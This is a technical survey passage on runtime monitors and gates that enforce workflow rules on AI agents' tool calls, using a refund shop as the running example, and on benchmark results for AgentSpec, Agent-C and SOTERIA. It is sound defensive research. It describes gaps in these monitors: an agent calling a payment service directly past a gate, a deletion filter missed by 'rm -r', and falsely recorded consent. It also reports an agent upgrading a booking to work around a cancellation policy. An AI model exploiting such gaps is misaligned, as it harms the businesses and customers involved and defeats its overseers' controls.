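With a workflow model made of rules, a checker can follow each rule separately, and it needs no search. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, develop this approach for rules like those in DECLARE. Many older monitors treat the trace as the start of a run that goes on forever. Here the logic assumes that the run will end at some unknown point, as business processes and agents' tasks do. At every event, each rule has one of four verdicts:

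- *permanently satisfied*: the rule holds and no later step can break it;
- *temporarily satisfied*: the rule holds now, but a later step could break it;
- *temporarily violated*: the rule does not hold now, but a later step could still fulfil it;
- *permanently violated*: the rule is broken and no later step can repair it.

In the faulty refund run, the two rules from the refund example develop like this:

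| Event | No R unless E has come before it | An N must eventually follow every R |
|---|---|---|
| I | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| L | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| R | permanently violated | temporarily violated |
| N | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied |

The software gets these verdicts from a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, in which each event moves the run along one arrow. The second rule is $\Box(R \rightarrow \Diamond N)$ in temporal logic, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Its automaton needs only two states, "no notification owed" and "notification owed". Some states are accepting, meaning the rule would hold if the run stopped there. A state's verdict depends on whether it is accepting and on which states the run can still reach from it. "Notification owed" is not accepting,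 but an N leads to a state that is, so the violation is temporary. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that labelling states this way gives the right verdict. An earlier technique with "coloured" automata had used the same labelling without a formal proof. The slow part, building the automaton, happens before the run, after which each event takes a single step.

The temporary verdicts are useful for agents. A prefix-alignment only finds no deviation in I, L, E, R, while a rule monitor shows that a notification is still outstanding. If the run ends in that state, the violation becomes final. The monitor also identifies the broken rule immediately, without having to choose between equally good explanations, but it doesn't show whether the missing check or the refund was the mistake.

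De Giacomo and colleagues also allow rules about the verdicts on other rules. The shop could require a manager's review whenever the rule about the prior check becomes permanently violated, so that the monitor checks for the review as well as the violation. Such rules can also state which rule takes priority when two conflict. For example, if a customer withdraws consent to all messages after the refund but before the notification, no continuation can satisfy both the notification rule and a ban on contacting her, even though the run has not yet definitively broken either.

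A permanent verdict can hide later faults when one run covers several orders. If an agent works through forty refunds and checks only the first, that check permanently satisfies "no R unless E has come before it", and the other thirty-nine refunds pass. If it skips the first check, the first refund permanently violates the rule, and later omissions don't change the verdict. The shop needs a separate copy of the rule for each order number, so the monitor has to read the data in the calls. An established list of requirements for compliance monitors includes tracking several instances of one rule within a single case, according to *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (Klessascheck and Pufahl, 2025).

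### How rarely published studies check in real time

Researchers have used these techniques on live processes much less than one might expect from the number of algorithms. In *Reviewing Conformance Checking Uses for Run-Time Regulatory Compliance*, Klessascheck, Knoche and Pufahl (2024) surveyed studies that applied conformance checking to laws, guidelines and industry standards, and found that people still did several of the steps by hand.

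Klessascheck and Pufahl's 2025 review extends that survey to 58 studies published up to May 2024. Of the 41 that described their method as conformance checking, 38 used software tools but neither automated the check nor ran it in real time. Only two worked in real time. Of the 17 that used other compliance techniques, one monitored continuously and sent alerts. In all 58 studies, people wrote the workflow model by hand, and only 15 reported validating it with experts or others involved in the process. These counts cover only published research, so they don't show how many companies run live checks without writing about them.

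In the compliance literature, "run-time" checking often means only that the check uses records of real executions instead of a design document, and those records may be months old. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which concerns a language for writing legal norms, distinguishes more clearly between auditing, which works on complete logs after the fact, and dynamic compliance checking, which works during execution.

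One of the real-time studies concerned hospital patients with unstable angina. During treatment, the software assembled clinical events into a trace, compared it with the treatment rules and sent possible violations to the hospital's information system, where clinicians could correct or accept them. This depends on someone having time to respond before the next important step. An agent can finish a five-call refund before anyone has read the alert, so a live alert about an agent needs to trigger an automatic response, such as halting the run, to be useful.

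## Which violations can be stopped before they happen?

A gate can't enforce every rule by refusing proposed calls. Some violations become certain only when it is too late to refuse anything, and some come from events the gate can't control. Security researchers worked out these limits for ordinary programs well before AI agents existed.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting the run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, the rules that forbid something outright. His proof relies on the fact that such a monitor can observe only the steps taken so far.

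The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run obeys the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor also has no information about later steps, and the run may stop at any moment. It must therefore forbid any prefix that breaks the rule, along with every continuation, even if some continuation would obey the rule. Finally, the monitor must act after a finite number of steps, so every run that breaks the rule must contain a finite prefix that already breaks it.

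These conditions together give the definition of a safety property. If $P$ is the set of runs that a rule allows, then for every run $\sigma$

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every bad run reaches a point after which nothing can repair it.

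The rule "no R unless E has come before it" fits this definition. After the sequence I, L, R, no later action can undo the violation, so a gate can safely block R when only I and L have come before it.

The rule "An N must eventually follow every R" does not fit. It is a liveness property, so any unfinished run can still continue in a way that satisfies it. When the agent proposes R after I, L and E, a halting gate can allow the refund and risk the run ending without a notice, or refuse it and block a run that would have been correct. A halting gate can therefore guarantee the rule only by refusing all refunds. This is why Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to the check on the finished trace. The shop could instead require the notice before the refund. A gate can enforce that order, but the customer then hears about a payment that may still fail.

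Schneider describes the monitor's rule as a security automaton. It tracks a run like the automata used in live rule monitoring, except that the monitor halts the program when no arrow fits the next step. The eligibility rule needs only two states. In "not checked", every step except R is allowed, and E leads to "checked", where R is allowed too. If R leads back to "not checked", each refund needs a fresh check. The gate only has to store the current state, however long the run becomes.

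The proof assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. An agent that can write and run code might call the payment service directly, bypassing a gate around the refund tool.

### What a deadline changes

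Suppose the shop requires the notice within ten minutes of the refund. A live checker can now detect a breach as soon as ten minutes pass without a notice, so the rule is a safety property. But a halting gate still can't prevent the breach, because time keeps passing after it halts the agent. Schneider had already noticed this, so he claimed only that every enforceable rule is a safety property, but not the converse.

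*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends the theory to events that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as a tick of the clock. It calls the events that a monitor can prevent controllable. In one example, a delivery must follow a request within three time units. The monitor has to accept a request followed by three ticks, since the delivery may still arrive in time. If a fourth tick comes before the delivery, it breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it.

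Their other example is also a rule about time, but a monitor can enforce this one: nobody may log in for three time units after a failed login. The monitor can only observe the failed login and the clock ticks, but the login that would break the rule is controllable, so the monitor can block it. In general, a monitor can prevent a breach if the event that completes it is controllable. Similarly, a shop can forbid refunds for 24 hours after a customer's bank details change. The gate can't prevent the change, but it can refuse the refund until the 24 hours are up.

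A similar problem arises when another system acts last. Suppose the shop must not ship an order after refunding it, and the warehouse uses separate software. The refund gate may detect the shipment but can't stop it. The gate can enforce a stricter rule by holding each refund until the warehouse confirms that it won't ship the order. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but forbids some acceptable runs. Here, customers whose orders the warehouse would never have shipped must now wait for that confirmation before they get their refunds.

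A deadline counted in steps works differently because stopping the agent also stops the count. If the next call after R must be N, the gate can refuse any other call, but a stopped agent still sends no notice. Schneider's example is an online seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still stop working and deliver nothing. For the shop, the gate guarantees that the agent won't start another refund while it owes a notice, which limits the damage to one customer.

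Basin and colleagues show that software can decide whether a rule is enforceable, and build the monitor if it is, provided that a finite automaton can express the rule. The refund rules meet this condition. Deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so large rule sets could take very long, and no general procedure exists for the more expressive class of context-free languages.

### Monitors that can hold back or add steps

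In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) gave the monitor more options. Their edit automaton can suppress a step the program attempts, or insert one it didn't. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that what happens always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged in substance.

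An edit automaton can enforce the notice rule by delaying the refund. When the agent calls R, the monitor reports success but does not yet issue the refund. When the agent calls N, the monitor carries out both steps in their original order. If the agent never calls N, the refund never happens, so the rule holds either way. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all.

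If runs always end, edit automata (monitors that can suppress or insert actions) can reportedly enforce every rule that software can decide and that an empty run satisfies. Since agents' tasks normally end, this seems to remove the barrier to enforcing liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. Some rules still can't be enforced on endless runs. For example, if an agent must send a notice for each refund but always issues the next refund before sending the previous notice, at least one notice is always outstanding. A monitor that preserves the order of steps can then never release everything it holds. Even in a finite run of forty such refunds, it would hold the first payment until the agent had sent the last notice.

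The larger difficulty is that a monitor can't always pretend to carry out an action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then undo the email, because the reply depends on someone outside the system. The same problem arises with the refund if the notice must quote a reference number from the payment service. The monitor would have to invent the number or make the payment. And if the payment fails when the monitor releases it, the agent will already have acted on a false report of success.

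The monitor could also let the refund through and send the notice itself, either immediately or when the agent gives its final answer. If it sends the notice immediately, it suppresses the agent's own notice as a duplicate. If it waits, it needs a signal that the run has ended, which a crashed agent may not produce. A monitor with its own clock could meet the ten-minute deadline by sending any outstanding notice after nine minutes. To send the notice at all, the monitor would need the customer's address, a suitable text and access to the mail system. Ligatti and colleagues mention missing secret keys as one reason a monitor may be unable to insert a step. If the notice is always the same, it is simpler to have the refund tool send it, so that sending it doesn't depend on the agent.

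### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a shop promises to treat customers in the same situation equally. Anna and Ben return the same model of jacket on the same day for the same reason, but the agent refunds Anna and rejects Ben's claim. Both traces follow the workflow, yet the shop has broken its promise.

No check of individual traces can enforce this promise. A shop that refunds both customers is consistent, so the checker must accept Anna's trace, which shows a refund. A shop that rejects both is also consistent, so the checker must accept Ben's trace, which shows a rejection. The checker will therefore also accept a shop that refunds Anna and rejects Ben, because that shop produces the same two traces.

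Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give such rules their name and a general theory. An ordinary rule is a set of allowed traces, and a system obeys it if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed *sets* of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on the others. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes a rule from computer security that has the shape of the equal-treatment rule. In simplified notation, it requires for any two runs $t$ and $t'$ that

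$$\text{in}(t) = \text{in}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{out}(t) = \text{out}(t')$$

so the same inputs must always lead to the same outputs. For the shop, the inputs would be the facts of the claim and the output would be the decision.

Two traces are enough to prove a breach of this rule, and no later run can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider call this type of rule 2-safety, or k-safety in the general case where the proof needs at most k traces. A checker can therefore find a breach as soon as the second decision arrives, if it has stored the first.

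Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built monitors that do this for AI classifiers. They treat all decisions as one long sequence of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $z_i$, and require for every pair that

$$d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_Z(z_i, z_j) \le \delta$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Z$ measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are. After each decision, the monitor lists every earlier case with a similar input and a dissimilar output, so that a person can examine them. It took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, even for large models. A clean record doesn't prove that the system treats people equally, since the pair of customers that would expose the difference may not have appeared yet.

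These monitors raise alarms after a decision, but a gate with the same records could block Ben's rejection before it takes effect. For this to work, the agent would have to record the rejection through a tool instead of only telling Ben. Someone would also have to define which claims count as similar. And the gate would enforce consistency with past decisions even if the refund to Anna was a mistake. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) proposes a one-sided rule, in which later decisions must be at least about as favourable as earlier ones for similar people. Under that rule, a shop that had been too strict could become more lenient, but if Anna's refund was a mistake, the shop would have to keep granting similar claims.

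With other hyperproperties, a gate can't identify an action to block because later runs could still correct any apparent violation. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which enough quick responses can bring back down however slow the service has been. The same applies to rules that require a matching run to exist. To show that complaint histories don't influence its decisions, a shop might require that for every rejected customer with such a history, it has also rejected an identical claim from a customer without one. A missing match may still arrive later. An auditor can check both kinds of rule for a fixed period by examining all its runs after it ends.

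For many rules about several runs, it matters whether more runs may follow. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) distinguishes an unlimited series of runs from one with a known maximum number of runs. According to *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024), no general procedure can determine whether a given rule is suitable for monitoring when the series is unlimited.

### One function for every policy

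In March 2026, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", proposed a common form for the rules that an organisation applies to its agents. Each policy $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ the path so far, $s^*$ the proposed action and $\Sigma$ a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor can later reproduce every decision. For the eligibility rule, it returns 1 if $s^*$ is a refund and $P_i$ contains no check, and 0 otherwise.

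The shared record $\Sigma$ lets a gate enforce more rules. Kaptein and colleagues use it for information barriers, for example to stop an agent from working with a bank's trading side after it has read confidential deal data. The record could also hold past refund decisions, which would let the gate compare Ben's case with Anna's.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan both list Kyvvu B.V. as an affiliation, and the paper's reference implementation is that company's product.

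Static access control is a special case of this framework, as the abstract states. A list of permitted tools corresponds to a function that depends only on the agent and the type of action, not on the path, and returns 0 or 1. Prompts are not a special case, although the abstract lists them as one and the body of the paper contradicts it by describing prompting as "not a case at all". An instruction never to refund without a check may make bad refunds rarer, but it doesn't evaluate or stop a proposed refund.

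A policy that depends on earlier steps can sometimes be enforced without runtime evaluation, though Kaptein and colleagues argue that it cannot. The shop could replace the separate refund tool with one that checks eligibility and pays only if the check succeeds. A plain list of permitted tools would then rule out unchecked refunds, with no need to examine the path. Their argument is more convincing where the steps have to remain separate. An agent may need to read a customer database for one task and send external emails for another, and only the path shows whether it is about to email what it has just read.

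All the example policies in the paper either forbid a proposed action or limit the conditions under which an agent may run. None requires something to happen eventually, which fits Schneider's result. If the agent stops after R, the engine has no proposed action to evaluate. Treating "finish the task" as an action would help, because a policy could then reject that action while a notice is still outstanding. Blocking the finish wouldn't send the notice, but the engine could remind the agent to send it.

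It is also doubtful whether the scores are probabilities. The policy against data leaks divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale, so level 3 out of 5 gives 0.6 whatever the actual chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores indicate severity and that nobody has calibrated them against real violations. They combine the scores for one action as

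$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

which gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, even if all ten react to the same fact. The paper does warn that many low scores can add up to block a useful action.

The organisation's overall risk budget can also miss a violation, because it counts only the score at the last step of each task. In the faulty run I, L, R, N, the eligibility policy returns 0, 0, 1, 0. If the engine only logs violations, as the paper recommends for new policies, the run adds nothing to the total. The policy would have to keep returning 1 after the breach for the budget to count it. This makes no difference if a gate blocks R, because the run then never reaches N.

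### The earliest moment for each type of rule

The table applies when every relevant call passes through the gate and the rule's author has stated it correctly. A "halting gate" is one that can only refuse calls or stop the run.

| Type of rule | Refund example | Earliest prevention | Earliest detection without prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden order of steps | No refund before an eligibility check | Halting gate, when the agent proposes the refund | Just after the refund |
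| Limit on data | No refund above the order total | Halting gate, when the agent proposes the refund | Just after the refund |
| Waiting period | No refund for 24 hours after a change of bank details | Halting gate, when the agent proposes the refund | Just after the refund |
| Breach completed by an outside event | No shipment after a refund | Not at the shipment; a stricter rule can block the refund | When the shipment appears in the records |
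| Obligation without a deadline | A notice follows every refund | Not with a halting gate; possible if the monitor can delay the refund or send the notice | When the run ends |
| Obligation with a deadline in time | A notice follows within ten minutes | Not with a halting gate; possible if the monitor has a clock and can send the notice | When the ten minutes have passed |
| Obligation with a deadline in steps | The next call after a refund is the notice | Halting gate, at any other call, but the notice may never go out | Just after the wrong call |
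| Equal treatment | The same claim gets the same decision | Gate with records of earlier runs, at the second decision | Just after the second decision, or in an audit if the checker sees only single runs |
| Average over all runs | The mean time to a refund is under two days | No definite breach to prevent while more runs may follow | Only in an audit of a closed period |
| Required matching run | Each rejection of a customer with a complaint history has a match without one | No definite breach to prevent while more runs may follow | Only in an audit of a closed period |

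## How well do current systems stop forbidden tool calls?

In the reported tests of two recent systems, Agent-C and SOTERIA, no agent under their control broke a rule. Like the earlier AgentSpec, both check each proposed tool call before it runs and can refuse it. A gate that can halt an agent can in theory enforce a rule such as "no refund before an eligibility check", so a score of 100% is plausible. But the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because each team scored its agents against the same rules that its gate enforced.

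### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions to test) and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. Just before the transfer, the rule tests whether the recipient is a verified family member. If Bob is the user's son, the payment goes ahead. If the agent has picked a new colleague with the same name, it must first ask the user to confirm.

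A rule can respond by stopping the action, asking the user, running a different action that the rule's author specified, or having the language model re-examine its own step. The last option leaves the decision to the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule will be followed.

For the refund agent, the trigger would be the refund, the check would be "this order has had no eligibility check", and the response would be to stop. The language has no built-in terms for "before" and "after", so a programmer would have to write a function that searches the trace for the check. A rule can also activate when the agent finishes, so the shop could use one to send any missing notice, much like Ligatti and colleagues' monitors that insert steps.

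Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of system. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, every hazardous action by simulated household robots in ten categories of task, and every breach of traffic law by self-driving software in the tested scenarios. The checks added only milliseconds. Most of the published example conditions concern the current action or situation, such as whether a command is destructive or an object is fragile, so these results are little evidence of how well AgentSpec enforces rules on the order of steps.

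The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. For the household robots, 95.56% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. For the self-driving software, its rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. The enforcement software was the same, so the weaker results come from the rules.

### Agent-C: a solver query on every proposed call

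Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C specifically for rules about order. Its language has terms such as *Before* and *After*, which the software translates into first-order logic. The refund rule becomes

$$\forall t:\; T_t = R \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\; T_{t'} = E \,\wedge\, o_{t'} = o_t \,\wedge\, y_{t'} = \text{eligible}$$

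where $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$, $o_t$ the order number in its arguments and $y_t$ its output. In words, every refund needs an earlier eligibility check on the same order, and that check must have succeeded. Because the formula compares order numbers, a check on one order doesn't permit a refund on another.

Suppose the agent proposes R after I and L. Agent-C adds the call to the trace, combines the trace and the rules into one formula, and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to determine whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. None could, because no later step can put a check before this refund, so Agent-C blocks the call. If the agent proposes R after I, L and E, Agent-C allows the call, even if another rule requires a notice after every refund, because the agent can still send one. Agent-C therefore blocks a call only when no continuation could satisfy all the rules, which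 is the condition Schneider derived for halting monitors.

After a refusal, the model has to generate a different call. With open-weight models, where developers can read the probabilities for each next word, Agent-C deletes the text back to the start of the tool's name and generates the call again, with a penalty on repeating the violation. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it inserts a harmless call that puts an error message into the model's context.

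Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. With backtracking, the agent completed 42% of retail tasks and discarded about 18 tokens (short pieces of text) per run. With repeated prompting, it completed 37% and discarded about 257 tokens per run. The agent broke no rules with either method.

Agent-C can also look up facts that the trace doesn't contain. In one test, a customer returned items bought with a credit card and wanted the money sent to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still attempted the PayPal refund. Agent-C's rule queries the shop's records for the original payment method, so Agent-C can refuse the call even if the agent never looked it up. This works only if no other software changes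 the records between the query and the refund.

Agent-C checks rules about later steps with another query when the agent tries to finish. If a notice is still outstanding, the run ends in an error state and the notice is not sent. Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance covers only runs that end without this error.

### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. To these they added 34 hostile tasks, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed every rule. Utility is the share in which it followed every rule and also completed the task. For the ordinary tasks, the results were:

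| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row.

The paper's abstract reports that Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures match an average over all 199 tasks, including the hostile ones. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules on only 23.5% of the hostile retail tasks, which lowers its average considerably. For a shop with mostly honest customers, the improvement from 93% is more relevant.

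According to the abstract, utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The table's figures for ordinary tasks, weighted by the number of tasks, are lower, rising from about 66% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61% to 64% for GPT-5. In both cases, the gain is three to five percentage points.

Agent-C's checks took time. With Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

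### Checking the workflow before deployment

Some developers define an agent's workflow in code as a graph, with a node for each step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks and runs six structural checks on them before the agent is deployed. In one example, the developer of an email agent adds a step for drafting replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those replies would never go out. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. A gate would miss this error because there is no forbidden call to refuse.

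Agentproof can also check that a person approves every sensitive action. It removes all the human-approval nodes from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the refund tool, some path leads to a refund without approval. The same method would show whether any path to a refund skips the eligibility check. For more complex rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with a finite automaton for each rule and searches all the combined states.

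Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows they had built themselves and found structural defects in 27% and a missing human-approval step in 55%. They point out that these figures show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are in real systems.

These checks depend on how much of the workflow the graph contains. If a single node lets the model choose among all five refund tools, the graph has no order to check. Some frameworks also let the graph change during a run, so the earlier result may no longer hold.

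### SOTERIA: a verified plan and a monitor

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the language model write a plan for each task and verify the plan before any tool runs. In a conversation, the model writes a new plan after each message from the user. The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a graph of states connected by tool calls, with conditions ("guards") that determine which branch the run may take. For a refund, it might look like this:

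| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | I | Look up |
| Look up | L | Check |
| Check | E | Decide |
| Decide | none | Pay if the order is eligible, otherwise Denied |
| Pay | R | Notify |
| Notify | N | Done |

"Done" and "Denied" are the final states. The guards are the two conditions in the "Decide" row.

SOTERIA passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier, which tries to prove that every tool receives valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck (as it would if "Decide" had no branch for ineligible orders), and that every path through the plan obeys every rule. In He and colleagues' example, an airline agent plans to cancel a reservation because the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, but the plan doesn't check whether the customer has already taken any of the flights. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model receives the broken rule and tries again, up to eight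 times.

If no version of the plan passes completely, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove the plan follows. To make a complete pass more likely, the model builds its plans from smaller, already verified plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds.

The agent then carries out the plan, but it may choose other tool calls. A separate monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests the result against the rules. It doesn't need a solver, because it can directly check the steps already taken. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can use the plan to find a permitted next step.

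### How the plan check covers required later steps

Dafny can also prove that a plan contains a required later step, such as the notice after a refund. For the proof, SOTERIA keeps a log of the calls along each path, with their step numbers, and tests every rule at each final state. The notice rule then becomes

$$\forall c \in R\;\; \exists c' \in N:\;\; c \prec c' \,\wedge\, \text{order}(c) = \text{order}(c')$$

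where $c$ and $c'$ are calls and $\prec$ means "comes before". If the plan went straight from "Pay" to "Done", the log at "Done" would contain a refund with no later notice, and the verifier would reject the plan before any money moved.

This is consistent with Schneider's result, which covers monitors that can halt a run but observe only the steps taken so far. SOTERIA's verifier has the complete plan and rejects plans with loops, so every path has an end where it can test the rule.

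But the proof covers only the plan, so the agent may still stop after the refund without sending the notice. SOTERIA checks again for outstanding steps when the agent finishes, but by then the refund has gone out. The verified plan makes the agent more likely to send the notice, because the agent keeps receiving the list of remaining steps, but it can't force the agent to act. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as described.

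### The optional strict mode

SOTERIA also has a strict mode that allows only the calls the plan permits at that point. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent tries the lookup just before the cancellation, the normal mode allows it because it breaks no rule, but the strict mode refuses it because the plan permits only the cancellation at that point.

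The normal mode therefore behaves like a rule-based workflow model, and the strict mode like a graph. In the strict mode, an agent couldn't export the customer list halfway through a refund unless the plan included the export. However, a language model writes the plan, and a manipulative message could lead it to include the export. If no rule forbade exports, that plan would pass verification and the strict mode would allow the export.

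The strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and doesn't use the separate monitor. The benchmark results below are for the normal mode.

### SOTERIA's results

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 tasks involving files, documents and command lines from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. The agents were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With SOTERIA, none of them broke a rule on any task. The highest conformance any rival system reached was 93%.

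Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the four models. Its results were:

| Tasks | Completed, unguarded | Completed without a violation, unguarded | Completed without a violation, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The agent broke no rules on the customer-service tasks and completed many more of them. In one unguarded retail run, it gathered everything it needed for an exchange but then handed the customer to a human. When a plan named the next step, it made the exchange.

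The Toolathlon results are much weaker. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With SOTERIA, it completed eight, all without a violation. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed seven tasks unguarded, two of them without a violation, and four with SOTERIA. Whether the guard is worth using depends on how much the broken rules matter. Most violations were failures to look at a folder before writing a file or to read the file back afterwards. Such a failure can overwrite someone's work, but it can also be harmless, so someone who only needs the finished file might prefer the unguarded agent.

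### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. The table shows the number of violations and, in brackets, the share of tasks completed without a violation. The first row, for agents without any guard, comes from their main test.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan and no monitor | 29 (34%) | 25 (28%) |
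| Unverified plan | 13 (44%) | 27 (32%) |
| Verified plan | 10 (46%) | 24 (32%) |
| Verified plan built from sub-plans | 12 (50%) | 22 (38%) |
| The same plan with the monitor | 0 (60%) | 0 (62%) |

Verified plans alone left 12 and 22 violations, and adding the monitor removed them all. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built from sub-plans passed verification, so most of the violations left by verified plans alone probably occurred when the agent departed from a good plan. Even with verified plans, the refund shop would need a gate on R.

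Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, but without it, many of the completed runs broke a rule. GPT-5.4-mini's total completion rate rose from 54% without the monitor to 60% with it.

The experiment didn't include a monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds to a monitor. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which He and colleagues tested with their own rules translated into its format. With GPT-5.4-mini, they ran the airline tasks five times and allowed SOTERIA three attempts at each plan instead of eight. SOTERIA completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation, and AgentSpec 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so it's uncertain whether a plan improves on a rule monitor alone for this model. In the single main run with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was far larger, at 88% against 56%.

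### What a conformance score of 100% measures

The gate checks each call against a set of rules, and the researchers then score the finished trace against the same rules. If every call goes through the gate and the software works, the score for rules that forbid a step must be 100%. Confirming this is still useful, because neither written instructions nor a language model that judged each call reached 100%. But a gate with no rules would also score 100%, just as a flower model, which allows any sequence of steps, fits every log.

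Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C reduced harm to zero on the hostile tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29.4% of the hostile retail tasks. They listed the harmful calls for each task by hand, but they count a case as harm only if the agent also broke the policy. The harm score is therefore not an independent test, because full conformance guarantees a score of zero.

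A run that breaks no rules can still defeat the purpose of a policy. In one of He and colleagues' unguarded airline tests, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation. It then cancelled both without checking whether any flights had been flown, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but none of their 24 airline rules forbids it. If the agent had paid for the upgrade with a card on file, looked up the reservation again and checked for flown flights, the upgrade and cancellation would apparently have satisfied every rule.

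A rule can also be looser than the policy behind it. The airline's policy sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 dollars for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount without testing which event occurred, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that pays 100 dollars per passenger for a delay therefore conforms. One Toolathlon rule blocks destructive deletions by searching a command for a few fixed strings, such as "rm -rf". The rule therefore misses "rm -r reports", which deletes a whole folder.

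A check can also fail when it relies on evidence the agent supplies. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent before a change, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record consent in the trace. If the agent calls it when the customer hasn't agreed, a rule that only looks for the call can't detect the mistake. The shop could avoid this by having the customer press a button that writes the record directly.

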